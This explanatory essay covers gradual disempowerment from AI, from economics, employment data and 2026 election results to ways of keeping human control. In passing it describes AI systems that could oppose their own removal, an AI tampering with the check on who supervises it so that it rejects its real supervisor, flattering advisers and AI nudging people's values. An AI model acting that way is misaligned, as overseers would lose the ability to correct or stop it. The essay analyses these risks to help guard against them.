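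In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained why people might be unable to reverse the changes even without such a disaster. By then AI systems would be doing almost everything, so nearly all those with the power to reverse the changes would oppose doing so, and people would have no other way to get the work done. The council that cannot drop its traffic software is in a similar position, except that these AI systems could also oppose being removed.

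### Damage that builds up until something breaks

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh is also concerned with slow change, but expects it to end abruptly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risk, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe, with accumulative risk. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

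The process has four stages. It starts with a small disturbance, such as an error in one AI model. The error then spreads to other systems that use the model's output. Its effects grow as later systems build on it or feed it back to where it began. Finally, the whole network crosses a threshold and changes abruptly. The Flash Crash went through similar stages within minutes, although the market recovered.

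Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and new ones have not replaced them. Fake material makes public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Each of these problems might be manageable alone, but together they leave a society with little trust, money or reliable information to draw on when something else goes wrong.

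Kasirzadeh's account includes harms that Kulveit and colleagues mostly leave out, such as cybercrime and biological weapons, and connects them to risks that researchers often discuss separately. It also implies a different warning sign, because in it society recovers more slowly or less completely from each shock, whereas institutions in a gradually disempowered society could recover very well while ignoring people's wishes. The 2040 story is a thought experiment, so it shows how a collapse might happen but not how likely it is. Societies also learn from smaller failures, as the stock exchanges did after 2010, and Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries between shocks.

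### What oil states show about need and influence

Kulveit and colleagues support the link between need and influence with the example of rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil. Such a government can run the country and keep the elite and the army loyal without taxing the public much, and people who pay little tax are less involved in politics. Irwin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a government funded by taxes from AI.

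Researchers who study oil states disagree about how strong this effect is. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and reported in 2001 that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that other differences between countries could explain such a pattern. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian.

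Norway is the best-known exception to the pattern Ross found. It discovered its first major oil field in 1969, more than half a century after all adults gained the vote, and it has remained a democracy. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a new source of income. But Norway puts its oil revenue into a public fund and aims to spend only about what the fund is expected to earn, so the government still needs taxpayers to pay for most public services.

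Oil wealth also affects living standards and political influence separately. Saudi citizens are on average much richer than Venezuelans, but they do not elect their national government. Their position is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

Other cases show that a group's influence does not always match how much others need it. Slave owners in the American South depended on the people they enslaved, but used force to deny them any say. Being needed helps people only if they can refuse to cooperate and survive the consequences. Pensioners do little paid work but have considerable influence in most democracies because they vote. The power of their vote still depends on officials, police officers and taxpayers, who are human and mostly expect to be pensioners themselves.

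So a state's need for people seems to be one of several sources of their influence, and losing it would probably weaken them more in some countries than in others. Oil states only partly show what would happen, because even the richest still needs people in its army, police and offices. A state that had automated those jobs too would be unprecedented.

Irwin and colleagues recommend that governments tax the use of AI models, and that they introduce the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. This could prevent a shortage of public money. But a government that relied on the tax would, like an oil state, no longer depend on its citizens for revenue. Unless they had other ways to hold it to account, it would have less reason to look after them, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

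### Whether AI has begun to replace people at work

Kulveit and colleagues are forecasting a process that no country has gone through, and people have observed at most possible early signs of it. Researchers can test whether AI has started to replace workers, and the studies published in 2026 have mixed results.

The clearest sign of a change comes from US payroll records for millions of workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyse these records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* and summarise new results in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They classify occupations by exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in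 the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025.

Experienced workers showed no such gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. Employers had mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers.

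This pattern fits the idea that AI is replacing junior staff, but it doesn't establish the cause. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. But it remains when the researchers leave out technology companies and computer occupations, and it has kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

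Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no effect of AI on unemployment. They used the US government's monthly household survey to examine graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Unemployment among these graduates was no higher than the usual summer peak, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but had not been searching.

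Both American results could be right. Graduates who would once have become junior programmers may now take jobs less exposed to AI, so programming employment would fall without unemployment rising. Some graduates would be worse off, but people would still have useful work to offer.

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, found that companies in France had cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 contracts a year. But fewer people were also leaving their jobs, and total employment did not differ significantly between companies that used AI intensively and other companies.

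Many French companies already use AI, though perhaps not extensively. Genre and Parpais report that, in a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 companies, two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions. The companies expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that existing studies cannot yet determine the total effect on jobs. It adds that some employers blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

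Youth hiring has fallen in Canada too, but Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was the cause, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

None of these studies measures influence, and employment could be a late sign that people are losing it. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise while machines take over some tasks, then collapse shortly before machines can do them all. This is probably because people are in demand for the remaining tasks until too few are left. If the model is right, good wages now are weak evidence against the forecast. But then neither rising nor falling wages would refute it, so testing it requires other evidence, such as labour's share of output over many years or the share of major business decisions that companies leave to AI.

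The fall in junior hiring could matter even if total employment holds up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice, which is harder for AI to reproduce than textbook knowledge. People gain that experience by starting as juniors. A company that hires few juniors now may have few experienced people to choose from in ten years, which would give it another reason to use AI instead.

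## What could stop the drift: owners, AI advisers, voters and public resistance

If companies and governments stop needing people's work, people might still keep their influence by owning the machines, consulting AI systems loyal to them, or voting for politicians who promise to restrain the technology. Some critics of the gradual disempowerment argument think these would be enough to prevent disempowerment. Others expect a few people to end up with most of the power instead.

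### Owners

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that ownership could help people keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would lose influence as they stopped earning wages. Davidson answers that the income would still go to somebody. If AI systems own nothing, all of it goes to the people who own capital, such as shares, land and data centres. Competition does not force a company to let its software keep the profits, because an owner can leave every decision to the software and still collect the money.

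AI systems that earned wages might not get rich. Companies can produce computing power quickly, so copies of a system could multiply until competition between them pushed their wages down to their running costs. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50 per cent and give the revenue to people.

Under this argument, owners are protected, but they are a small part of humanity. Suppose the richest tenth of people own 90 per cent of the capital and earn a quarter of the wages, and the economy then grows tenfold while wages disappear.

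| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 0 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 1,000 |
| Income of the richest tenth | 51 | 900 |
| Income of everyone else | 49 | 100 |
| Everyone else's share | 49% | 10% |

Nine-tenths of the population could end up with twice as much money as before but a much smaller share of the total, even if no machine owned anything. Davidson accepts that AI could concentrate economic power in this way without a coup, since the owners would only have to let the market run its course. But he doubts that the owners would lose their power too. If AI systems do what their users want, he guesses that the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes nearly the opposite view in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He calls disempowerment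 the baseline even if developers solve misalignment, though neither he nor Davidson bases his judgement on measurements.

In the comments under the post, Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson that owning a share of the whole economy is difficult when technology is transforming it, because the most valuable companies may not exist yet. He added that property rights and taxes work only as long as a state enforces them. Davidson objected that property already depends completely on the state. That is true, but today a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while someone who lived entirely on dividends could not.

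Another commenter pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading AI companies. That has partly changed. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). But someone who invested $10,000 at that price would own about one 130-millionth of the company. The shares might provide an income but would give their owner practically no say in what the company does.

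Kulveit doubts that even large owners would keep control, because income can be collected in people's names even if they have little say over it. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors began collecting customs duties around the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. The authority's name still includes the king's title, but he no longer decides what the duties are or how the money is spent.

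A third commenter disputed that British kings lost their power gradually and peacefully. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this history. On this reading, the example fits a violent AI takeover better than a gradual loss of power. The example still shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it. But the kings knew they were losing power and fought to keep it, as rich owners presumably would.

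### Loyal advisers

Davidson thinks that the people at the top would see the danger coming. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If developers have learned to make AI do what its users want, each of these people could have a truthful and extremely capable AI adviser. It would warn them that they were on a path to losing power themselves, and they would change course. Ordinary people could also have AI advisers to represent their political interests and help them coordinate.

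Kulveit's main answer is that organisations would align their AI systems with the organisation, not with the people who nominally run it. He thinks a president or chief executive often serves the institution more than directs it. If a government's AI systems are loyal to the state as a whole, officials may end up approving decisions they have no real power to change. Making the systems loyal to the president instead would move the country towards personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

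Davidson asks why the people in charge would not notice this and adjust the systems' goals, and why a system loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. But those purposes are so broad that a ministry's software could protect citizens from crime and illness very effectively and still treat their objections as delays. Whether a leader could correct the software would depend on who had the authority to change its instructions, and in a democracy the law deliberately divides that authority.

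Companies also might not sell truthful advisers. In a scenario that Davidson wrote to test his own view, customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, and developers stop offering systems that are truthful about subjects that make the developers look bad. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations more favourably than average when they had come away with false beliefs, which is a little evidence that customers would have such preferences. However, an AI system has to be accurate wherever customers can check it, and Davidson thinks this accuracy might carry over to questions they cannot check. Companies would also have reason to keep truthful systems for their own use.

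Even good advice might not help if each leader would lose by acting on it alone. Davidson compares the problem to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation can last. The two car parks kept their prices high in this way, and rival companies or countries could similarly keep to a limit on automation. But they would need to detect cheating and punish it before the cheat's lead became too large for punishment to work.

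It could be hard for one country's AI to confirm that another country's AI would keep a promise, because it might first have to inspect the other system's training data and code. The second country would refuse, fearing that the inspecting AI would pass on its secrets, and it could not rule that out without inspecting that AI in turn.

Much also depends on whether keeping people in charge causes a single delay or recurring ones, which the paper's defenders and critics dispute in online discussions. Suppose two companies each double in size every year, but one pauses for a month to make sure that its AI will keep deferring to its owners. If it pauses only once, it will stay at 94 per cent of its rival's size. If it has to pause for a month every year, it will be 56 per cent of its rival's size after ten years and 18 per cent after thirty. A single pause might be enough if an AI system could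 reliably supervise its own successors, but the delays will continue if people have to check each new system themselves.

The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Davidson says that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either involve misaligned AI or leave some people in power. Kulveit agrees if "aligned" means that a system carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, but disagrees if it means that the system does roughly what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Developers could achieve this modest version without the ambitious one, and Kulveit's argument applies to that case.

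Davidson suspects the gap would not last, because companies could set millions of AI researchers to work on closing it. His own test scenario includes a reason they might not. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete. People who hand over more to AI get ahead of their neighbours, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as that machines deserve to inherit the future. Research into what people are losing attracts less and less money. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that return a tiny amount of value and direct the rest, more than 99 per cent, to their own ends. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, but still thinks cultural change on such a scale is unlikely.

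### Handing decisions to a trustworthy system

Davidson also argues that refusing to hand decisions to AI could be a grave mistake, although both sides have so far treated handing them over as a danger. This is because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a trustworthy system might get them more of what they want. For example, a council whose engineers usually failed to cut journey times gains control by delegating the task to software that cuts them whenever the council asks.

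Chin and colleagues' definition, though, also requires that the council be able to change its goals later. Davidson says that letting people make important decisions might come to look like letting a ten-year-old make them. A child in the care of wise adults may have an excellent life but does not control it and cannot dismiss the adults. Delegation increases people's control if they can withdraw it. If they cannot, it gives them good results for as long as the system's judgement stays good.

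In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. He points out that power-to can grow for everyone at once. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients can do more too. So if AI systems become powerful, people do not necessarily become powerless.

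Bales distinguishes three ways in which people could be worse off:

- Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach also has power over a team, but the players accept it and benefit from it.
- Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they cannot get food, shelter or company.
- Disenfranchisement means that humanity has no influence over the direction of civilisation. People might run the Earth comfortably while machines decided what happened in the rest of the galaxy.

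Incapacitation resembles absolute disempowerment, and disenfranchisement is an extreme form of relative disempowerment. Bales mainly asks whether AI systems that seized power would cause these losses, and finds that the worst outcomes depend on strong assumptions. For instance, some systems would have to pursue goals with almost no limit in time or scale, and people would have to be unable to correct those goals. If the systems wanted power over people, they would also have to be capable enough to overpower them but not so capable that human labour and threats no longer mattered. Even then, the systems might do better by trading with people than by using force. Bales considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative.

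These doubts weaken the case for a deliberate takeover more than the case for gradual disempowerment. A system that doesn't need human labour and isn't threatened by human anger has little reason to dominate people, but it also has little reason to bargain with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this situation. Bales also notes that many systems with modest goals could together take what people need, but leaves that possibility for other work.

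### Resistance

All these arguments are about what owners, leaders and machines would do. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the gradual scenarios leave out everyone else. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues use only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss makes the next one more likely. He says the societies in these scenarios slide towards disaster with hardly any organised opposition.

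Jedlička argues from history that people may resist the drift. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI and demanded rules to protect their work. People often try to restore a freedom they feel is being taken away, a response psychologists call reactance. Those who lose their jobs or independence to AI could therefore organise against it, while those who make their living from the industry organise to defend it. Countries would also diverge, because their laws and institutions differ.

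Jedlička calls the turning point a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a supposed threshold after which AI improves extremely fast. A social singularity happens when people expect such a threshold and react strongly enough to change how AI develops. Their reaction could then make the forecast wrong, just as drivers who hear that a road is empty may fill it.

Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, because both accounts mention forces that push back. Neither says much about when opposition would succeed, but Jedlička does not settle that either. He accepts that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, that failed uprisings can strengthen the existing order, and that society could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

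The outcome may depend on when people resist. The screenwriters could put pressure on studios only because studios still needed their scripts. If AI takes over more of people's work, they might become angrier about it but have less power to resist.

### The American elections of November 2026

The US midterm elections were an early test of whether voters would react, and they reacted most clearly to data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, counts 41 local ballot contests, of which the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Both Democratic and Republican areas voted for restrictions.

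Poll results seem to conflict on how much this mattered in other races. More than half of voters said data centres were a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres as their most important issue in a New York Times/Siena poll before the election. In another poll, taken after the election, AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1 per cent.

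The results are compatible because the polls used different questions. A voter can care about several issues but choose a candidate based on one of them. For example, most Republicans in the exit polls opposed a data centre in their own area but still mainly voted for Republican candidates.

Some coverage credited AI with a larger role. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication had pro-AI records. But Republicans in Congress were on average much friendlier to data centres than Democrats, and it was a very bad election for Republicans. Showing that those records caused their defeats would require a comparison with Republicans who defended similar seats but had different records. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI did not decide people's votes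 outside certain local races and ballot measures, which fits the polls better.

Political spending did not protect the AI industry. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by technology investors, started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that similar groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. This is evidence against a simple version of the tobacco comparison, in which profits reliably buy political influence, although the tobacco industry had decades to build its influence.

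The elections could have large effects even though AI was the deciding issue for few voters. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia included opposition to data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. California officials have since proposed emergency shutdowns of AI systems and independent monitors inside AI companies.

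Jedlička is right that people do not simply watch, but voters stopped only construction, which is visible and local. To build, a company needs land, electricity and planning consent, and residents have some say over all three. It does not need their consent to replace its own accounts department with software. The resistance succeeded where companies still needed something from the public, as Kulveit and colleagues' account of influence would predict.

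Voters were also clearer about what they disliked than about what should replace it. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser whom Mills quotes, said people felt that the world was "less and less in their control", but nobody yet had a robust set of policies for workers. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the winning party to divide over AI because its new members agree on little (*Will Democrats splinter on AI?*). The elections took place while people still staffed every office and counted every vote, so they are weak evidence about a state that could run without people.

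### Slow adoption

Opposition has more time to work if AI spreads slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that it will. They separate progress in AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and both from diffusion, the slower process by which people and organisations change how they work. Factory owners, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Diffusion is even slower in fields where mistakes can kill people.

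Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to unfold over decades, as people spend more and more of their work specifying tasks for AI and supervising it. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

The evidence from 2026 supports this view less than the evidence from 2024 did. *Was this the AI election?* reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than 14 times the figure a year earlier. Some of that growth may have come at competitors' expense, but organisations are buying AI much faster than they once bought electric motors. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* reports an estimate by the research organisation METR that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had doubled in a year. This was largely because AI was speeding up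 the company's own work, so diffusion is feeding back into invention in at least that industry.

Elsewhere, organisations have bought AI but have not yet reorganised around it. The employment studies from France and the United States found no widespread loss of jobs, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. People's leverage depends on whether an organisation needs them, and an organisation can give everyone an AI assistant within weeks and still need nearly all its staff.

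Davidson argues that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait because the process is slow. A coup might be over before anyone could respond, whereas a gradual process would give people time to study it and better AI to study it with. This is reasonable for problems that stay easy to reverse, but not for those that lock-in makes harder to reverse with each year of delay.

### What would change people's minds

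Each proposed safeguard makes predictions that people could check before the outcome is settled.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it works | Evidence that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Shareholders vote to restrict a profitable AI system and the company complies | Owners receive their dividends but repeatedly fail to change what companies do |
| Loyal advisers | AI systems give users unwelcome warnings, and leaders reverse plans because of them | Providers withdraw the most truthful systems, or leaders hear the warnings and feel unable to act |
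| Delegation | Organisations take tasks back from AI when they choose to, at a cost they can bear | Organisations want to take tasks back but cannot |
| Public resistance | Voters obtain limits on how companies and governments use AI, and the limits last | Construction stops in one place and moves to another, while automation continues |
| Slow adoption | Organisations use more AI every year and still depend on people for important decisions | Whole departments and public offices run without staff soon after the technology allows it |

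Kulveit and Davidson both expect ordinary people's share of income to fall, so a fall would not settle their dispute. They disagree about whether the people at the top can keep control of their AI systems. Davidson would have reason to change his mind if the heads of a powerful organisation understood that its AI systems were taking control from them, tried to stop it and failed, even though the systems were working as intended. Kulveit would have reason to change his mind if such people regularly succeeded, including when it cost their organisation money or put it behind a rival.

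## What people need in order to keep the ability to intervene

The head of an organisation can take back control from its AI systems only if the organisation has kept the means to do so. The failures in traffic, trading and medicine suggest six conditions that it can test before it needs them.

| Condition | How to test it | Failure it guards against | Safeguard already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
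| Somebody has the authority to change the goal | Have that person or body change it on a trial basis | The system keeps pursuing a goal that nobody wants any more | The British Treasury restates the Bank of England's inflation target at least once a year |
| Some measurements lie outside the system's influence | Check whether the figures would improve if unhappy people simply left | Steering looks like success | The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks households about crimes, including those they never reported to the police |
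| People have enough time to act | Time a rehearsal and compare it with how fast the harm would grow | The right decision comes too late | Stock exchanges pause trading automatically |
| A fallback works without the system | Switch the system off at a busy time | Stopping the system does more harm than the fault | Many American traffic signals have a separate device that sets them flashing if it detects conflicting green lights |
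| People are still practised in using the fallback | Have the ordinary staff run it without warning | Nobody remembers how to take over | The US Naval Academy resumed lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015 |
| The organisation can afford to leave | Ask another supplier for a price | Lock-in | Many countries let customers keep their phone number when they change provider |

Nobody designed these safeguards for today's AI, but they show that people have met each condition somewhere. The Bank of England also shows that an owner can delegate a great deal and still choose the goal. Its committee sets interest rates as it sees fit, while the elected government sets the inflation target.

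The second condition is the hardest for an environment optimiser to meet, because even an independent survey relies on people whose lives the system has affected. A council can at least prevent the system from influencing who is counted. Suppose 60 of the 100 residents of a street like its closure to cars and 40 dislike it. Twenty of the unhappy residents then move away, and 20 people who like quiet streets replace them. A survey of current residents will show approval rising from 60 to 80 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey of the original 100 will still show 60 per cent.

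The third condition is that the total time needed to notice a problem, decide on a response and carry it out must be shorter than the time before the harm becomes hard to undo. Suppose the software's timings are slowing the buses, and the bus company will cut routes after six months of poor results. A survey every three months could take three months to reveal the problem. If the council then needs a month to decide and the supplier needs three months to change the software, the response arrives a month too late. A monthly survey would reduce the total to five months, even if the council and the supplier worked no faster.

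### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

An organisation also has to find out where its own arrangements are likely to fail. Safety engineers can do this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson. Older methods mostly look for parts that might break, whereas STPA treats an accident as a loss of control, in which a system moves outside the limits that keep it safe. This can happen while every part works as intended, as it did at the two-road junction.

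Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, applied the method to AI. It has four steps, which a council could apply to its traffic software as follows:

1. Identify the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable, such as an ambulance failing to reach a patient. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss, such as more traffic than the city could handle if the software stopped.
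2. Draw the control structure, which shows who instructs whom and what information comes back. Here the council instructs a duty engineer, who can overrule the software, which controls the signals. Journey times and complaints travel in the other direction.
3. For each instruction, list the ways in which giving it or failing to give it could create a hazard.
4. Work out why each of these might happen.

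The table applies the last two steps to one instruction, which is to return the signals to fixed timings.

| How the instruction could be unsafe | Example | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The engineer leaves faulty software running | The software has been compensating for the problem, so journey times look normal |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | The engineer switches to fixed timings during an evacuation | The engineer does not know how much traffic has grown |
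| It comes at the wrong time | The switch happens after queues have blocked the junctions | The engineer needed approval from a manager |
| It lasts for the wrong time | The software is back in charge after one quiet week | The council took the quiet week as proof that the fault had gone |

Barrett and colleagues studied the simplest arrangement, in which a person supervises a process that contains an AI system. They examined each part, including the person's rules for making decisions and understanding of the AI, and the channels that carry instructions and information. Some of the causes of lost control they list come from the AI. For example, a system with its own goals might tamper with the check that verifies who is giving it orders, then reject its real supervisor as an impostor.

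People and institutions are behind many of the ways the ability to intervene is lost. Supervisors may refuse to stop a system because their organisation depends on it. They may overestimate what it can do and give it a task beyond its abilities, or underestimate it and rely on safeguards meant for a weaker system. They may also relax a rule because there have been no accidents, which can be a matter of luck. A system with a one-in-ten chance of a serious accident each year has a 59 per cent chance of going five years without one.

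Barrett and colleagues tried out their list on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search chat messages for bomb threats. They found the method straightforward to apply, but this is only weak evidence that it works, because they were testing their own method on a case they made up. They cite stronger support from Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to an AI coding agent in 2025 and found that it can reveal causes that less structured methods may miss. Barrett and colleagues did not compare their list with other methods, and they accept that no method is guaranteed to find every hazard.

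The result also depends on who chooses which losses to consider. If the supplier of the traffic software carries out the analysis, it will probably include crashes and breakdowns but might leave out residents' loss of any say over where the traffic goes. The remaining steps would then not cover the causes of that loss.

Leveson's work on accidents suggests that an organisation should repeat the analysis regularly. Controls often weaken over time, as staff become complacent or their understanding of the process goes out of date. Eventually some event exposes several weaknesses at once. An investigation that deals only with that event leaves the weaknesses in place, so Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a review whenever somebody changes the system.

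### Which conditions fail first in the city

No city has run software with the reach of the hypothetical traffic system, so one can only reason about the order in which the six conditions would fail. Measurement would probably fail first, because the council can compare the district the software runs with the others only until the software runs them all.

The council could keep the old timings in a few districts chosen at random. It could also move versions of the software between districts, as in context swapping, so that no version benefits from the changes it made. Both methods would be imperfect, because drivers cross between districts and take the effects with them. But without any reliable measurements, the council will also struggle to notice when the other conditions fail.

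Engineers would lose practice next. Suppose a city has 300 signalised junctions and retimes each one every four years. Five engineers then share 75 retimings a year, or 15 each. If software takes over all but 30 of the junctions, each engineer does only one or two a year. The council could meet this condition in the year the software arrives and fail it a few years later, even if it dismisses nobody.

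Traffic could then grow beyond what the fallback can handle, because the software has made driving easier. Suppose the old fixed timings can handle 36,000 vehicles an hour, the software raises this to 42,000, and traffic grows from 35,000 to 40,000. When the software was first installed, the council could have returned to the old timings safely. If it did so now, 4,000 more vehicles would arrive each hour than the signals could handle, and 8,000 would be waiting after two hours. The council therefore has to test its fallback against present traffic, and either update the old timings or limit how much traffic grows.

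As the software starts to manage tolls, parking and route advice, abandoning it becomes harder, because bus companies and delivery firms plan their work around it. The council may still have the legal authority to change the software's goal, but every change disrupts other people's plans. If one private company runs the tolls and another runs the route advice, no single body has the authority to change the goal of the whole system.

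The time people have to intervene depends more on the type of harm than on the software's reach. A fault that blocks a junction causes harm within minutes. Changes in where people live and work take years, so the council has longer to act, but the evidence that it should act also takes longer to appear.

### Measuring how much influence people have

A council could meet all six conditions and still never use its power to intervene, because the system had changed what people wanted. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that this is a danger even with AI that faithfully serves people's intentions. A system judged by how well it satisfies people can also succeed by making their wishes easier to satisfy. They define agency as people's power to control their present and future goals, which requires being able to predict the results of their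 actions and to change things.

Their formal definition of an agency-preserving interaction is based on how much agency people would have after the AI acted. They want designers to make preserving agency a goal in its own right, with a penalty for reducing it, because a system that treats agency as one preference among many could trade it away.

Penalising an AI assistant for removing people's options can change what it chooses. Suppose an assistant can arrange a commuter's travel in two ways. The first is worth 10 points to the commuter but ties them to a single provider and removes three of their five ways of getting to work. The second is worth 8 points and removes none. An assistant that considers only the benefit will choose the first. If it also loses a point for each option removed, the first scores 7 and the second 8, so it will choose the second.

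Mitelut and colleagues also simulated people who receive recommendations from truthful AI systems that never force them to do anything. The systems used temporal-difference learning, a family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. Small random biases grew as people and systems interacted. Where the systems could affect people's values, they changed those values drastically, even when their influence was between a tenth and a hundredth as strong as the other influences.

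A weak influence can prevail if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose other influences push a person's opinion one unit up or down at random each day. After *n* days, these pushes typically add up to about √*n* units, because most of them cancel out. If an AI steadily pushes the opinion by a tenth of a unit a day, its pushes add up to 0.1*n* units, which matches the typical random total after 100 days. With a push of a hundredth of a unit a day, this takes 10,000 days, or about 27 years. But real influences are not purely random. Friends who notice someone drifting may pull them back, and a steady pull of the same strength would cancel the AI's push.

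Mitelut and colleagues suggest a fixed limit on how far an AI system may influence people's values. They also argue that AI systems will increasingly have to judge effects on human agency, because people will not be able to predict those effects. This conflicts with the need for measurements that the system does not shape. If the traffic software assessed its own effect on residents' freedom, the council would have no independent way to find out if the assessment was wrong. A different system could make the assessment, but somebody would still have to check it. Mitelut and colleagues also acknowledge that modelling the future agency of many people would take a great deal of computation.

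People need to know how to use their options, so counting those options is not enough. An online post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, gives the example of an AI that hands somebody a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. The person can do almost anything but doesn't know how. Formal measures such as Turner and colleagues' POWER have trouble with this case because POWER assumes that the agent will make the best use of every option. The post warns that such measures may also be poor targets for an AI to maximise.

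The easiest thing to measure is how much people use AI, but heavy use can mean that they have more power or less. If programmers let AI write all their code, they may be building things they could never have built alone, or they may be approving work they no longer understand. *A few quick thoughts* recommends adding other evidence to the usage figures:

- interviews with people who use AI in a particular job
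- people's own reports of whether they feel disempowered
- tests of whether they can predict what a system will do
- tests of whether supervisors reject examples that they ought to reject

Self-reports should be treated with caution, since the users whom Sharma and colleagues studied gave unusually favourable ratings to conversations that had left them with false beliefs. Planting errors for a supervisor to find gives firmer evidence. Suppose one in 1,000 of a system's decisions is faulty. A careful reviewer will approve about 99.9 per cent of decisions, and one who doesn't look will approve them all. Over 1,000 decisions, there is a 37 per cent chance that no fault comes up and the two reviewers have identical records. If the council plants 20 obvious faults, the careful reviewer will catch most of them and the other will catch none.

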